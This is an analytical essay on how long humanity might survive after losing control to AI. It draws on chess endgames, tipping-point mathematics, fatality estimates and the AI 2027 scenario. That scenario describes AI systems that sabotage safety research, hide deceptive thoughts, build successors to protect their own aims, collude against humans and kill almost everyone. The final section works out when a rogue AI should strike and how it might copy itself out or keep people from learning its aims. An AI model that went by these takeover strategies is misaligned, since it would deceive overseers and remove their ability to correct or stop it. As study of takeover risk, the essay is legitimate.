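### A model of when to launch

Bostrom considers that possibility in his timing paper. He deliberately leaves out future generations and asks when people alive today should want superintelligence, if they want to live as long and as well as possible. He compares them to a patient considering an operation for severe heart disease. The operation might kill the patient, but the disease will if it isn't treated.

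In the simplest version, people have 40 years left without superintelligence. A successful launch cures ageing and disease and gives everyone the death rate of a healthy 20-year-old, which corresponds to a life expectancy of about 1,400 years. A failed launch kills everyone at once. If the probability of failure is *x*, launching immediately increases life expectancy when

(1 − *x*) × 1,400 > 40,

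which is true whenever *x* is below 97.1%. If success would add only 20 years of life, the limit falls to 33.3%.

Bostrom then adds the option of waiting while safety research reduces the risk. If the risk starts at 20% and falls by a tenth each year, the best wait is about eight months. If it starts at 50%, the best wait is 9.4 years. Discounting the future at 3% a year lengthens these waits to 2.6 and 11.3 years. In a more detailed version, safety research goes fastest just after developers have built a system that is ready to launch, because researchers can then study the actual system. In that version, the best plan is often to build the system quickly and then pause for some months or a few years. Bostrom says the analysis doesn't by itself support any particular policy, and he lists many ways a badly designed pause could backfire.

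In *Full speed ahead*, the mathematician Olle Häggström describes the paper as an argument for accelerating AI, a position he finds abhorrent in present circumstances. He is 58 and worries that AI will kill him before he reaches 65. Bostrom argues that older people should generally want an earlier launch than younger ones, because they have less time to wait. He accepts that many won't, since people disagree about the risk and care about others, including people not yet born.

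Failure in the model is immediate, so there is no harm delay, but it is easy to add one. Suppose a failed launch left people with an average of 20 more years before the AI systems killed them. The condition becomes

(1 − *x*) × 1,400 + 20*x* > 40,

and the highest acceptable risk rises from 97.1% to 98.6%. In the version where success adds only 20 years of life, it rises from 33.3% to 50%. So for someone who counts only living people, a long harm delay is a reason to take a bigger gamble, especially when the prize is modest. The delay has this effect even though nobody in the calculation can use it to reverse the failure.

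### Losing power without dying

All these figures assume that a takeover ends in everyone's death, which it might not. In *AI Takeover and Human Disempowerment*, the philosopher Adam Bales distinguishes three ways people could lose power: domination, incapacitation and disenfranchisement.

Domination means AI systems hold illegitimate power over people. Power over others can be legitimate, as when a basketball coach directs a team with the players' consent and for their benefit. Incapacitation means people can no longer build good lives for themselves because they lack food, shelter, meaningful activities or company. Disenfranchisement means humanity has lost its influence over the direction of civilisation.

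In the invented case from the first section, these losses happen at different times. People are disenfranchised in 2031, when they lose the last means of stopping the AI systems. They are also dominated from then on if, as some philosophers think, the mere ability to control people counts as domination. They are not incapacitated until 2037, when the food runs out. The six-year delay therefore applies only to incapacitation and death.

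Bales also describes a much milder outcome, in which people keep most of the Earth's resources while AI systems build a civilisation across the rest of the galaxy. This might happen because the systems care slightly about human welfare, or because people keep weapons so destructive that taking the Earth would not be worth it. Humanity would have no say in most of what happened in the galaxy, but daily life could be excellent. Bales leaves open whether this counts as disempowerment.

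For people alive today, this kind of benign rule might be better than the present. Its value in the long term depends on what the AI systems do with the galaxy. Bostrom's definition of existential catastrophe concerns the potential of all intelligent life that originated on Earth, not only the human species, so a flourishing machine civilisation might fulfil much of that potential. If the machines were not conscious, it would fulfil almost none, because nobody would be there to enjoy the wealth.

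People might survive an AI takeover without power and with little to live on, an outcome between extinction and benign rule. Parfit asked readers to compare peace, a nuclear war that kills 99% of people and a war that kills everyone. He thought the difference between the two wars was much greater than the difference between peace and the smaller war, because the survivors could rebuild a civilisation that might last a billion years. Survivors of an AI takeover might never have that chance, so their survival might count for little on the long-term view, however much it mattered to them.

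How well AI systems rule could also matter on the long-term view. *Beyond Existential Risk* (2026), from the research organisation Forethought, argues that an exclusive focus on existential risk makes sense only if likely futures are either extremely good or nearly worthless. If many likely futures fall between these extremes, a somewhat better future under AI rule is worth working for, even if people never regain control.

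Bales doubts that the worst forms of disempowerment are likely. They depend on AI systems having goals so large and long-lasting that no amount of power is enough. A system whose only goal is to give good advice on one share purchase has little reason to seize control of civilisation. He considers the arguments for the more extreme assumptions speculative and the question unsettled.

### How many people would die?

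The most detailed estimate comes from *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover* (2025) by the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt, published by Redwood Research. It assumes that misaligned AI systems have seized effectively all power. Greenblatt guesses that about 50% of living people would then die on average, and that there is a 25% chance of extinction within 300 years. He describes the notes as low-effort and the topic as very speculative.

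Greenblatt gives three reasons why people might die. The AI systems might kill them to take over or to keep power afterwards. They might want people dead for its own sake, which he considers unlikely. Or they might expand industry until the Earth is uninhabitable, perhaps by boiling the oceans, without caring about the people living there. He puts the chance of extinction from industrial expansion at about 15%.

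That figure is fairly low because keeping people alive would take so little time and so few resources. Greenblatt estimates that it would probably slow the systems' expansion by less than a month and use well under a billionth of the resources they could eventually reach. Even a very weak preference for human survival might be enough to save people, and he thinks there is about an 85% chance that the systems would have one. It might come from their training, or from a wish to trade with other beings who care about humans. A preference that weak might save people only by moving them into shelters while the natural world was destroyed.

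One reader of the notes put the chance that AI systems would care even a little about people at no more than 10–15%. The reader argued that if developers could make a system keep caring about people after it became superintelligent, they would probably have prevented the takeover too. John Clark Levin also expects more deaths than Greenblatt does. In *John Clark Levin's Shortform*, he estimates that a takeover would kill about 89% of people on average, partly because a misaligned system might not weigh tradeoffs so sensibly. Christiano is closer to Greenblatt. In a 2023 comment on the LessWrong post *But why would the AI kill us?*, he wrote that the chance of billions of deaths in a takeover was "more like a 50% than a 99% chance."

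These are personal judgements with no data behind them, and the gap between 50% and 89% is about three billion lives. Greenblatt still thinks moderate disagreement about the number shouldn't change what people do now, because a takeover would leave humanity without power and probably make the future much worse even if most people survived.

The causes of death also differ in timing. People killed to make a takeover succeed would die during it, with no harm delay, while industrial expansion might take years to kill the rest. Greenblatt notes that failed takeover attempts by other AI systems could kill many people before one succeeds, for example by releasing a pandemic, and that measures which don't prevent an eventual takeover could still reduce those deaths. A vaccine stockpile would be worth having in that case, even though it wouldn't restore human control.

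## Models in which the outcome is settled before the end: chess endings and tipping points

A defender of the checkmate argument has to show that people could reach a position they can't recover from long before they suffer. Computers have proved that some chess endings are positions of this kind. In the equations that climate scientists use to study tipping points, a system can also pass the last moment when a remedy would work while little seems to be happening. When that moment comes depends on how strong the remedy is.

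### Endings that computers have solved

An endgame tablebase is a computer-generated list of every position that a given set of chess pieces can form. For each position, it records which side wins if both play perfectly, and how many moves the win takes.

Programs build these lists backwards from the end of the game. To find White's wins, a program first marks every position in which Black is checkmated. It then marks each position from which White can move to one of those. Next, it marks each position in which Black is to move and every legal move leads to a marked position. Black has lost in these positions, even though the game is still going on. The program repeats the last two steps until it finds nothing new to mark. It finds Black's wins in the same way, and every position left over is a draw.

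A king and queen against a lone king can form about 40,000 positions, and the side with the queen never needs more than ten moves to win. Each extra piece multiplies the number of positions by about sixty, so the tables that record the outcome of every seven-piece position cover about 424 trillion. In 2012, researchers using a supercomputer at Moscow State University found the longest win with seven or fewer pieces, a position in which White can force checkmate in 549 moves even if Black plays perfectly.

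Nobody could see this by looking at the board. After playing through long wins of this kind, the chess writer Tim Krabbé thought a grandmaster would understand the moves no better than a beginner. Experts have also misjudged much shorter endings. In 1851, Bernhard Horwitz and Josef Kling proposed that a king and knight could hold out against a king and two bishops by setting up a fortress, a formation the attacker cannot break. More than a century later, tablebases showed that the bishops generally win, in at most 78 moves.

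A chess position can be lost for hundreds of moves without looking lost, and the checkmate argument relies on this being possible in principle. But the proof that such a position is lost depends on checking every legal move, which nobody has done for a full chessboard. Players with a full board usually can't tell whether a difficult position is lost. People in the invented 2032 case would be in the same situation, with far more possible moves and no agreed rules. They would have good reason to keep trying, because they couldn't know it was useless.

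### The fifty-move rule

Even a proven loss can turn into a draw. Under the fifty-move rule, a player can claim a draw if fifty moves have passed without a capture or a pawn move. In one position with a queen and knight against a rook, bishop and knight, the stronger side needs 517 moves to force a decisive capture. In an ordinary tournament, the defender would claim a draw long before that. Players call such a position a "cursed win", or a "blessed loss" from the defender's side.

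Under the fifty-move rule, the length of the delay decides the result. The defender can claim a draw if the attacker needs sixty moves to force a capture, but not if the attacker needs forty. The same position can have different results in different competitions, because the International Correspondence Chess Federation lets players claim a win from a tablebase however long the win would take.

An AI takeover could have an equivalent of the fifty-move rule if something outside the contest would stop the AI systems before they did serious harm. For example, their machines might wear out before the systems learned to make spare parts. A ten-year delay could then save people when a one-year delay would not. The checkmate argument would still be valid, but its premise that the loss of control is permanent would be false.

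The outside limit would have to be one that the AI systems couldn't remove. FIDE, the world chess federation, has changed the fifty-move rule several times, allowing more moves in some endings and then withdrawing the exceptions. If the winning player could make such changes during the game, the rule wouldn't protect the losing player. AI systems with decisive power over human affairs could presumably change human laws, but they couldn't change physical limits such as how fast metal corrodes.

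### Can a better player win a lost position?

Tablebases assume perfect play, but real opponents make mistakes. Games played at "odds" are a convenient way to measure how much this matters. The stronger player starts with a piece missing, often in a position that would be hopeless against an equal opponent.

*When do brains beat brawn in chess*, an essay on LessWrong, describes an amateur's games against Stockfish 14, one of the strongest chess programs. The amateur estimated their own rating at about 1,100, against roughly 3,549 for Stockfish. Those ratings imply that with equal pieces the amateur would win about one game in 1.3 million. When Stockfish started without its queen, the amateur won nine games out of ten. Without two bishops, Stockfish won about half. Without a rook, it won about twenty games in a row before the amateur drew one, and the amateur took about thirty more games to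 win. The amateur lost every game in which Stockfish was missing only a knight.

The winning method was to avoid large blunders and exchange pieces whenever possible, because an extra queen counts for more as the board empties. An extra rook was less useful because it starts in a corner and often comes into play late, by which time Stockfish had usually won back most of the difference. The essay concludes that a large enough advantage in resources can defeat a much more capable opponent, and that people might have such an advantage over a rogue AI if they caught it early.

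A commenter objected that ordinary chess engines don't learn from games with unequal material, so a proper test would at least adjust the engine for them. The developers of Leela Chess Zero, an open-source program that learned by playing against itself, have since done this. The project's *Leela vs GM Joel Benjamin* (2025) describes two matches of fast games in which the program started without a knight. In March 2024, the grandmaster David Navara beat a version with an ordinary network, winning six games, drawing two and losing two. That December, a network trained for odds games beat Awonder Liang, a grandmaster with almost the same rating as Navara, winning six games, drawing seven and losing one.

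Other strong players did no better. Aleksandr Lenderman won two games and lost fourteen, according to Leela Chess Zero's *Fine tuning Lc0 network for odds games* (2024). Chessdom's *Hikaru Nakamura vs Leela* reports that Hikaru Nakamura, one of the world's best blitz players, won his first game with an extra knight and none of the next fifteen. He also lost a match with an extra rook, by 9.5 to 4.5, though he had expected the rook to make more of a difference. Kaufman, in *Hikaru completes trilogy with Leela*, records his surprise at the score.

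More thinking time helps the human a lot. In January 2025 Joel Benjamin, a 60-year-old former US champion, beat the program 4.5 to 3.5 with an extra knight and an hour per game plus thirty seconds a move. VnExpress' *Siêu máy chấp mã, thua Đại kiện tướng cờ vua*, a Vietnamese report, notes that he won the first two games by keeping the position closed, which chess programs have long handled badly. Leela Chess Zero's *Leela Odds Tournament in Jerusalem* (2025) covers 31 slow games in which club players and masters had an extra rook. The program won 18, drew eight and lost five, but it performed about 600 rating points below its level in blitz at the same handicap.

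The Jerusalem games also show how little room for error an extra rook leaves. Every player who won had a Stockfish accuracy score of at least 97%, while some players lost with 90–92%. The program kept the board complicated until its opponent overlooked something. In March 2026 the developers offered $300 to the first titled player who could beat it over thirty blitz games in which it gave up a queen in exchange for a knight. Leela Chess Zero's *Leela Odds Challenges on Lichess* (2026) reports that several grandmasters tried and only Jeffery Xiong, among the world's strongest blitz players, succeeded, by 20 points to 14.

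In all these games, the program starts in the bad position and escapes because it plays better than its opponent. After an AI takeover, people would be in the bad position and would probably also be the weaker players, so Leela's comebacks are no reason to expect that people could recover. If chess is any guide, people would be like an amateur who is a rook down against Stockfish and has almost no hope.

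The results are more relevant to the time before a takeover, when people would still have more resources than the AI. They suggest that a large enough lead in resources can make up for a large difference in skill, at least if people have time to think. They also suggest that estimates of a sufficient lead can go out of date quickly, since an extra knight was enough for Navara but not for Liang. No one knows how large a lead people would need outside chess, and the computer scientists Boaz Barak and Ben Edelman think superior planning is much less of an advantage in the real world than in chess.

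### A tipping point in one equation

A tipping point is a threshold at which a small extra push can change a system greatly and perhaps irreversibly. The standard simple model is

dx/dt = p + x²,

where x is the state of the system, p is the pressure on it and dx/dt is the speed at which x changes.

If the pressure is negative, say p = −0.04, x stops changing at two values, −0.2 and 0.2. The lower value is stable, so x returns to it after a small nudge. The upper value is unstable. From just below 0.2, x falls back towards the stable value, and from just above, it rises without limit. As p increases to zero, the two values move closer together and merge. Once p is positive, there is no value at which x stops changing, and it rises to infinity in a finite time. In what follows, runaway stands for serious harm.

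Suppose x starts at −1 and the pressure is 0.01. Runaway then comes at time 30.4, in the model's units. People can try to prevent it by resetting the pressure to a negative value, −q, where a larger q is a stronger intervention. This restores the stable state but also puts the unstable point at √q, so the intervention works only if x is still below √q when people make it.

| Pressure (p) | Strength of intervention (q) | Last chance | Runaway | Harm delay |
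|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.01 | 22.6 | 30.4 | 7.9 |
| 0.01 | 0.04 | 25.8 | 30.4 | 4.6 |
| 0.01 | 1 | 29.4 | 30.4 | 1.0 |
| 0.0001 | 0.01 | 303 | 313 | 10.0 |

The first three rows describe the same system heading for the same disaster at the same time, with a different remedy in each. As with the ball and the net, a stronger remedy moves the point of no return closer to the disaster. In this model, a long harm delay is a sign that the available remedies are weak.

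The last row shows what happens when the pressure is a hundred times smaller. The approach time grows from about 23 to 303, while the harm delay grows only from about 8 to 10. The exact formula is

harm delay = arctan(√(p/q)) / √p,

which is always less than 1/√q. With q = 0.01, the harm delay can't exceed 10 however gently the pressure is applied. Almost all the extra time comes before the last chance.

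The harm delay is short in this equation, where change speeds up as x grows, but it can be very long in other systems, such as the 549-move chess ending.

The last chance to intervene would also be hard to notice. With p = 0.01, x is between −0.3 and 0.3 for 25 of the 30.4 time units. When the weakest intervention stops working, at time 22.6, x has only reached 0.1 and is rising at 0.02 per unit of time, so someone who waited for x to move quickly before intervening would act too late.

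An intervention that comes too late to prevent runaway can still be useful. If people reset the pressure to −0.01 at time 24, a little after the last chance for that remedy, x continues to rise but more slowly. This delays runaway from time 30.4 to 33.7, and the last chance for the stronger remedy, q = 0.04, from 25.8 to 28.2. People who can manage only a weak response at first may therefore gain enough time to prepare a strong one. The delay after the first point of no return is useful here because the second has not yet passed.

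### Crossing a climate threshold and coming back

In the model, people can cross the threshold and return, which climate scientists call an overshoot. The pressure is positive from the start in every row of the table, but in the first row people have 22.6 time units to bring it back down.

*Constraining safe and unsafe overshoots in saddle-node bifurcations* (Enache, Kozak and colleagues, 2024) solves the case in which the pressure jumps above the threshold, stays constant for a while and then drops back to its original level. The system recovers only if the pressure drops before the system reaches the unstable point. Very small differences in timing can change the outcome. When the overshoot is one-fifth as large as the system's original distance from the threshold, the system recovers if the overshoot lasts 5.144 time units but runs away if it lasts 5.14415.

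For small, slow overshoots, there is a simple rule. Ritchie, Karabacak and Sieber (2017), in *Inverse-square law between time and amplitude for crossing tipping thresholds*, showed that a system avoids tipping if approximately

d × R × t² ≤ 16,

where R is the furthest the pressure goes beyond the threshold, t is how long it stays there and d depends on how quickly the system recovers from disturbances. An overshoot that is four times larger is safe for only half as long. Enache and colleagues found that large overshoots can be less forgiving than this. In some cases, one that is four times larger is safe for only a quarter as long, so the earlier rule would make the safe region look bigger than it is.

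Ritchie, Clarke and colleagues (2021), in *Overshooting tipping point thresholds in a changing climate*, applied the idea to simple models of four parts of the climate. One was the Atlantic Meridional Overturning Circulation, a system of ocean currents, for which they assumed a threshold of 4°C of global warming. In one simulation, warming peaked 1°C above the threshold and took about 3,500 years to settle at 1.5°C. The circulation collapsed and did not recover. In another, warming peaked 2°C above the threshold but settled at 1.5°C after 1,150 years. The circulation weakened severely but then recovered, despite the higher peak, because warming stayed above the threshold for less time.

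In the first simulation, the pressure fell back below the threshold, but by then the circulation had nearly reached its collapsed state, and no amount of further cooling would have revived it. Removing a cause doesn't necessarily undo its effects. A government that restricted AI after years of neglect could face the same difficulty if the institutions it needed had already stopped working.

In the 2021 models, ice caps and the Atlantic circulation could survive overshoots lasting centuries, while the Amazon forest and the Indian monsoon could survive only years or decades. A peak of 3.5°C that took 350 years to settle at 1.5°C melted the ice cap but spared the forest, whose threshold it never reached. When the peak was 5°C and settled in 120 years, the forest was lost and the ice cap survived. Loss of control over AI might likewise happen at different speeds if courts, armies and companies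 each had their own threshold.

Peter Cox, a co-author of the 2021 paper, thinks these results should encourage anyone who has given up because a threshold is near. In Mongabay's *Reversing warming quickly could prevent worst climate change effects* (2021), he says there is always value in trying to slow and reverse warming. Steven Lade, who did not work on the paper, worries that readers will take it to mean that action can wait for a century. The models support both Cox's advice and Lade's worry. Action is still worthwhile after crossing a threshold because there may be time to return, but the return has to happen before a second, less visible boundary.

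### States from which people can stay safe

In viability theory, developed by the French mathematician Jean-Pierre Aubin, the safe side of that boundary is called the viability kernel. It is the set of states from which the available controls can keep a system safe forever.

Suppose the system is safe as long as x is no greater than 1, and the strongest remedy is to set the pressure to −0.01. The viability kernel is then every state up to x = 0.1. Between 0.1 and 1, the system is still safe, but people can no longer keep x from rising above 1. In the first row of the table, the system enters this region at time 22.6 and leaves it at 29.4. In the invented case from the first section, the world would be in the equivalent region from 2031 to 2037 if the permanence premise is true. A stronger remedy of −0.04 would extend the kernel to x = 0.2.

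A tablebase applies the same idea to chess. Once a program has marked every position that Black loses, the remaining positions are Black's viability kernel, and Black can stay in it by choosing the right move each time. According to the checkmate argument, people could leave humanity's viability kernel years before they suffered any harm.

To draw the boundary of a kernel, one must know the rules by which the system changes and its current state. Chess players know both, while climate scientists know them roughly. Ritchie, Karabacak and Sieber explain how to estimate the important quantity in their rule from how slowly a system recovers from small fluctuations. Some risk remains even with that estimate, because random disturbances can tip a system even if the pressure on it never crosses the threshold.

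For loss of control over AI, nobody knows what x would measure or whether there is a sharp threshold. The tipping-point equation also doesn't include an opponent, whereas a misaligned AI might try to prevent people from switching it off and might hide its position on the graph. These models can show that a situation like the one in the checkmate argument is possible and consistent, but not that AI will produce one or how long it would last.

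### A model of losing skills to AI

One recent model applies tipping-point mathematics to AI directly, though to a narrower problem than takeover. Park, Kim and Han (2026), in *The enrichment paradox*, ask what happens to people's skills as they delegate work to AI systems. They describe a population with two numbers between 0 and 1: its skill, H, and the share of tasks it delegates, D. If everyone delegates equally, the equations are

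dH/dt = α(H + ε)(1 − H)(1 − D) − βHD

dD/dt = γ(K − H)(1 − D)D + δD²(1 − D).

In the first equation, people learn only from tasks they still do themselves, at a rate set by α, and they learn faster if they already have some skill. The small number ε lets them learn a little from scratch. They forget at a rate set by β, in proportion to how much they delegate. In the second equation, K is the AI's capability. People delegate more when the AI is better than they are, and γ sets how strongly they respond. The last term is social pressure from others who are delegating, and δ sets its strength.

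People who delegate lose skill, which makes the AI look better by comparison, so they delegate more. When K is below 1, the equations have two stable outcomes: full skill with no delegation, and no skill with complete delegation. An unstable point lies between them, as in the simpler model.

Park and colleagues then simulated 100 people with random variation, running the simulation fifty times for each value of K. Average skill stayed above 0.80 while K was below 0.80, but fell to 0.59 at K = 0.85, 0.16 at K = 0.90 and 0.05 at K = 0.95. They call the point of steepest decline K* and put it at about 0.85. Changing the other assumptions moved it between roughly 0.82 and 0.92. In the equations without randomness, full skill remains stable until K reaches 1. In the simulation, chance variation pushes people over the boundary sooner.

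To estimate K for real systems, Park and colleagues divided AI scores on four tests by expert human scores. GPT-4, released by OpenAI in March 2023, averaged 0.86, and GPT-4.1 averaged 0.96 in 2025. The researchers treat these ratios as upper bounds because tests may overstate competence in real work. If the ratios are right, AI passed the threshold more than three years ago. Even so, people may not have passed a point of no return, because in the model skills take time to decline and people can change how much they delegate.

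The evidence for skill loss is better than the evidence for a threshold. Students who had used GPT-4 freely scored 17% lower than others on exams without it. After 12 weeks of AI assistance, doctors performing colonoscopies found 21% fewer precancerous growths when working without the AI. Park and colleagues chose a forgetting rate to match each result, so, as they acknowledge, these studies help set the model's parameters but don't test it.

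Park and colleagues also fitted the model to 102 mathematics results from the international PISA school tests, covering 15 countries between 2003 and 2022. The model has three parameters and accounted for 94.6% of the variation. Two rival models fitted slightly better but needed 16 and 30 parameters, and a standard measure that penalises complexity favours the simpler model. But scores may have fallen for other reasons, such as curriculum changes, and Park and colleagues don't claim to have shown the cause.

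More fundamentally, the school data can't confirm the threshold K*, which comes from the feedback between the model's two equations. The fit uses only the first equation, because it takes each country's internet use as its level of delegation. Park and colleagues describe K* as a hypothesis derived from the model. They suggest testing it by measuring whether skills collapse suddenly as AI improves, and whether they return when people stop using it.

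The paper's closest claim to the checkmate argument is that a society that delegated for a decade would need centuries of practice without AI to recover. Its supplement estimates that going from no skill to half of full skill would take about 2,000 time units, with α = 0.05 and ε = 0.01. But the paper's first equation, with delegation set to zero, gives about 92. The supplement's figure is 1 divided by the initial speed of recovery, which ignores that people learn faster as their skill returns. Elsewhere the paper gives 77.8 for the same value of ε, close to the equation's result if people start with a skill of 0.01 instead of zero.

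The units are abstract, so 92 could mean about eight years if each unit is a month, or a lifetime if each is a year. Either would be a serious loss, but in the model, skill can always return if people stop delegating. They stay dependent because the AI remains better than they are and nobody has a reason to stop. In the terms of the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, this is closer to a loss of control that is extremely costly to reverse than to one that is impossible to reverse. Recovery could become impossible if AI systems prevented people from stopping, but the AI in the model has no aims and never resists.

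Some of the model's remedies are less effective than they first appear. At K = 0.90, requiring people to do 20% of their tasks without AI raises average skill from 0.16 to 0.31. The paper describes this as preserving 92% more capability, but 0.31 is still well below the 0.5 it treats as resilient. Raising the requirement to 40%, or two AI-free days in a five-day week, brings average skill to 0.53. The simulated population starts with a skill of about 0.8, so these figures apply to people who begin practising while they still have most of their skills.

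## Scenarios and exercises in which control is lost years before harm

Written scenarios include governments, companies and AI systems with aims of their own, all of which chess tablebases and tipping-point equations leave out. In the best known, *AI 2027*, almost everyone is killed two and a half years after humans lose control. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, published it on 3 April 2025 with four co-authors, including the forecaster Eli Lifland and the blogger Scott Alexander.

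### What a scenario can show

A scenario can show that each step in a sequence of events could follow from the one before, and which steps depend on somebody's choice. Both are useful here because a critic could reasonably suspect that any detailed account of a long delay between losing control and suffering harm would leave some step unexplained.

A scenario doesn't show how likely its events are. If a story has ten steps and each has an 85% chance of following from the last, the whole story has about a 20% chance. In AXRP's podcast interview *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026), Lifland says that vague claims are more likely to be true, but that specific ones are worth working out even when each is improbable. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus, in *The AI 2027 doomsday scenario has officially been postponed*, grants that the scenario is conceivable but gives it only a very small chance of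 happening exactly as written. Lifland could agree with that. Many other sequences might also put years between losing control and dying, and a single story doesn't establish their combined probability.

Kokotajlo and his co-authors wrote the story one period at a time until they reached the end, then threw it away and started again. They drew on about 25 tabletop exercises, in which people play governments, companies and AI systems, and on comments from more than 100 readers.

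Choosing the most likely next step each time leaves out wars, scandals and terrorist attacks, because no particular one is likely, even though some surprise of this kind will probably happen. An AI alignment researcher who otherwise admires the scenario makes this criticism, and adds that surprises can slow events down more than they can speed them up. The scenario therefore moves faster than its writers expected the world to move.

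### The race ending

The scenario has two endings, and people lose control in the one called "race". A fictional American company, OpenBrain, is about two months ahead of a Chinese rival, DeepCent. In September 2027 OpenBrain is running 300,000 copies of Agent-4, an AI system that does AI research better than any human. Training has rewarded Agent-4 for succeeding at tasks far more than for being honest, and its goals are now to keep doing research, gain influence and avoid shutdown.

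OpenBrain's safety team finds that Agent-4 does some of its safety research better when random noise is added to the model, as if the noise were disrupting deliberate sabotage. Tools that scan its internal activity keep picking up thoughts of deception and takeover. The team wants to stop using Agent-4 until it understands what is happening, but none of this is proof, and a pause might give China the lead.

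| Date | What happens in the race ending |
|---|---|
| October 2027 | A committee of company and government representatives votes 6–4 to keep using Agent-4 |
| November 2027 | Agent-4 designs a successor, Agent-5, to protect Agent-4's interests. The US president passes up a Chinese offer to pause |
| December 2027 | Senior officials start to rely on Agent-5 for advice. People probably have their last plausible chance of keeping control |
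| 2028 | The economy booms. The American and Chinese AI systems secretly agree to support each other against humans |
| 2029 | The two countries replace both systems with a shared one, Consensus-1, which inherits the aims of both. Most diseases have cures and poverty ends |
| Mid-2030 | Consensus-1 kills almost everyone, because people are in the way of its factories |

Counting from publication, the approach time is 32 months and the harm delay is 30.

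The outcome depends on a choice made near the end of the approach time. If two committee members had changed their votes, Agent-4 would have lost 6–4. People keep control in the other ending, "slowdown", which starts from the same meeting. Kokotajlo and his co-authors wrote that ending second, to show a more hopeful outcome from roughly the same starting point. The alignment researcher who praised the scenario finds only the race ending realistic and thinks the slowdown requires several miracles.

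Different groups reach the point of no return at different times. OpenBrain's safety researchers reach it in October, when they lose the vote and have nobody else to appeal to. The committee and the president don't reach it until December.

In the invented case from the first section, people discovered that they had lost control three years before they starved. In *AI 2027*, people make two discoveries. By 2029 everybody knows that the AI systems could overpower humanity, but most people think the systems are friendly. They learn otherwise only when the killing starts. The useful warnings all come before December 2027, and prosperity then makes people less willing to listen. By 2028 the people who worry about AI safety are ridiculed because the disasters they predicted haven't happened.

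### Why the AI systems wait

In the AI 2027 scenario, an AI called Agent-5 might be able to seize power openly in December 2027. It doesn't try, because people could probably still shut it down. Instead, it gives excellent advice, does favours for politicians and mostly follows the rules.

Agent-5 also needs more robots, because at the start of 2028 there are too few to run power plants, mines and chip factories without people. It has human workers build new factories under its instructions, and by the end of that year these factories produce a million robots a month. On its own, the robot economy would double in size about once a year. DeepCent's system is a rival with somewhat different aims, and a war between it and Agent-5 could ruin both. The two systems settle the rivalry in 2029 by merging their interests in Consensus-1.

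Consensus-1 could already defeat humanity, but it waits because every month adds to its power and makes success more certain. It stops waiting when its factories have filled the industrial zones and much of the ocean, leaving only the land where people live. So the delay before harm depends on how fast the systems can build and how much room they have.

Like the staff of Aguirre's slow executive, the AI systems also have far more time to think than people do. In the first half of 2028, a century of subjective time passes for the copies of Agent-5.

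The story is weakest on why people can't recover in 2028. In December 2027 they could still switch Agent-5 off if they tried. In mid-2028 it still needs their permission for major decisions, which they nearly always give. They stop wanting to intervene long before they become unable to, so for a year or more the point of no return is "soft" in the sense used in an earlier section. A presidential election is due in the middle of that period, in November 2028, and a new president might view Agent-5 differently.

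Kokotajlo and his co-authors answer that Agent-5 is better at politics than any human. They add that the story would still make sense if Agent-5 were only as persuasive as a typical corporate lobbyist. The second claim is hard to accept, because lobbyists often lose, usually to other lobbyists. The permanence premise holds only if Agent-5 is much more persuasive than that or faces no organised opposition.

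The alignment researcher doubts that Agent-4 would stay in its data centre. It would have read the scenario, would know that a committee might shut it down, and would therefore want copies of itself elsewhere. The researcher expects people to lose control mostly in 2028, and thinks a superintelligence might never need to massacre them. It could keep them as something like pets while better tools took over their work. In this version, people would lose control less quietly, since an escape is easier to notice than good advice, and the harm that follows would be harder to date.

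### How the forecast dates have moved

When the scenario came out, its writers considered 2027 the single most likely year for AI to reach general human ability, though their median estimates were later. They have revised those estimates several times. In January 2026 the Irish Examiner's *AI expert delays timeline for its possible destruction of humanity* reported that they now expected AI to write software autonomously in the early 2030s, with superintelligence in about 2034. The next month, in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) found that measurable progress was about 65% as fast as the scenario had predicted. They raised the figure to 75% in July.

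By then their forecasts had begun to move earlier again. The *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (AI Futures Project, 2026), from the organisation behind the scenario, moved Kokotajlo's median date for automated coding from late 2029 to mid-2028. In August, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead moved their dates slightly earlier still in the *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026).

A much larger change followed on 10 November 2026. METR, which evaluates AI systems, had estimated that Anthropic was progressing about twice as fast as in the past, and that AI accounted for roughly 80% of the speed-up. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) calculate that this puts AI's contribution five months ahead of the scenario. They all now expect that in 2027 a company will have AI that can replace its entire human research staff, unless developers deliberately slow down. They want the whole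 industry to pause and governments then to sign an international agreement, as in their later scenario *AI 2040: Plan A*.

Naam, however, uses data from inside OpenAI and Google in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* to argue that the tasks AI can handle are much shorter in real work than on tests. He finds that the length of research tasks AI could reliably complete at OpenAI grew far more slowly between June and October than the scenario had projected.

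These revisions concern when AI systems will acquire certain abilities, which helps determine the approach time but gives little information about the harm delay. The Irish Examiner noted that the 2034 forecast for superintelligence came with no date for the destruction of humanity. The blogger thezvi, in *Quickly, There's No Time*, also treats the point of no return and the date of death as separate forecasts, and quotes Lifland's worry that people might lose control within three to twelve months. If that is right, the approach time is a year at most.

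### Would an AI wait for decades?

The computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy, in *A rogue superintelligence could wait decades before striking*, proposes a much longer delay. He argues that an advanced AI might be functionally immortal, so it would lose little by waiting decades. It could make itself useful, earn trust and spread through power grids, banks, hospitals and supply chains until people depended on it for almost everything. By the time it acted openly, they would have forgotten how to manage without it and would have little reason to suspect it.

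The argument is right that an AI can gain by waiting, but it leaves out the risk of waiting. Suppose an AI has a 40% chance of taking over if it tries now, 60% if it waits a year and 65% if it waits two. Suppose also that each year there is a 10% chance that something ends its prospects for good. Waiting one year gives it 0.9 × 60%, or 54%, which is better than trying now. Waiting two years gives it 0.81 × 65%, or about 53%, so it should act after one. If the yearly risk were only 1%, it should wait at least two years. Over thirty years, an AI facing a 10% risk each year has a 4% chance of avoiding such an event, compared with 74% if the risk is 1%.

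Part of the danger to an AI that waits is that another company or country may build a stronger one with different aims. Another part is that its own developers regularly replace their systems. Being able to last for centuries doesn't protect it from replacement, because a stored file does nothing unless someone runs it. The AI must therefore make sure its successors share its aims. In *AI 2027* this is Agent-4's hardest technical problem, and Agent-4 has to solve it only once or twice. If a new generation arrived every year and each handover had a 97% chance of preserving the aims, the aims would have a 40% chance of surviving thirty handovers.

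People might also find out what the AI systems' aims are. In a discussion of the scenario, Lifland points out that the systems would have to stop people from learning how to check an AI's aims, perhaps after the systems had worked out a method themselves. He thinks a superintelligence could probably do this, but that having to do it might seriously constrain systems only somewhat more capable than humans.

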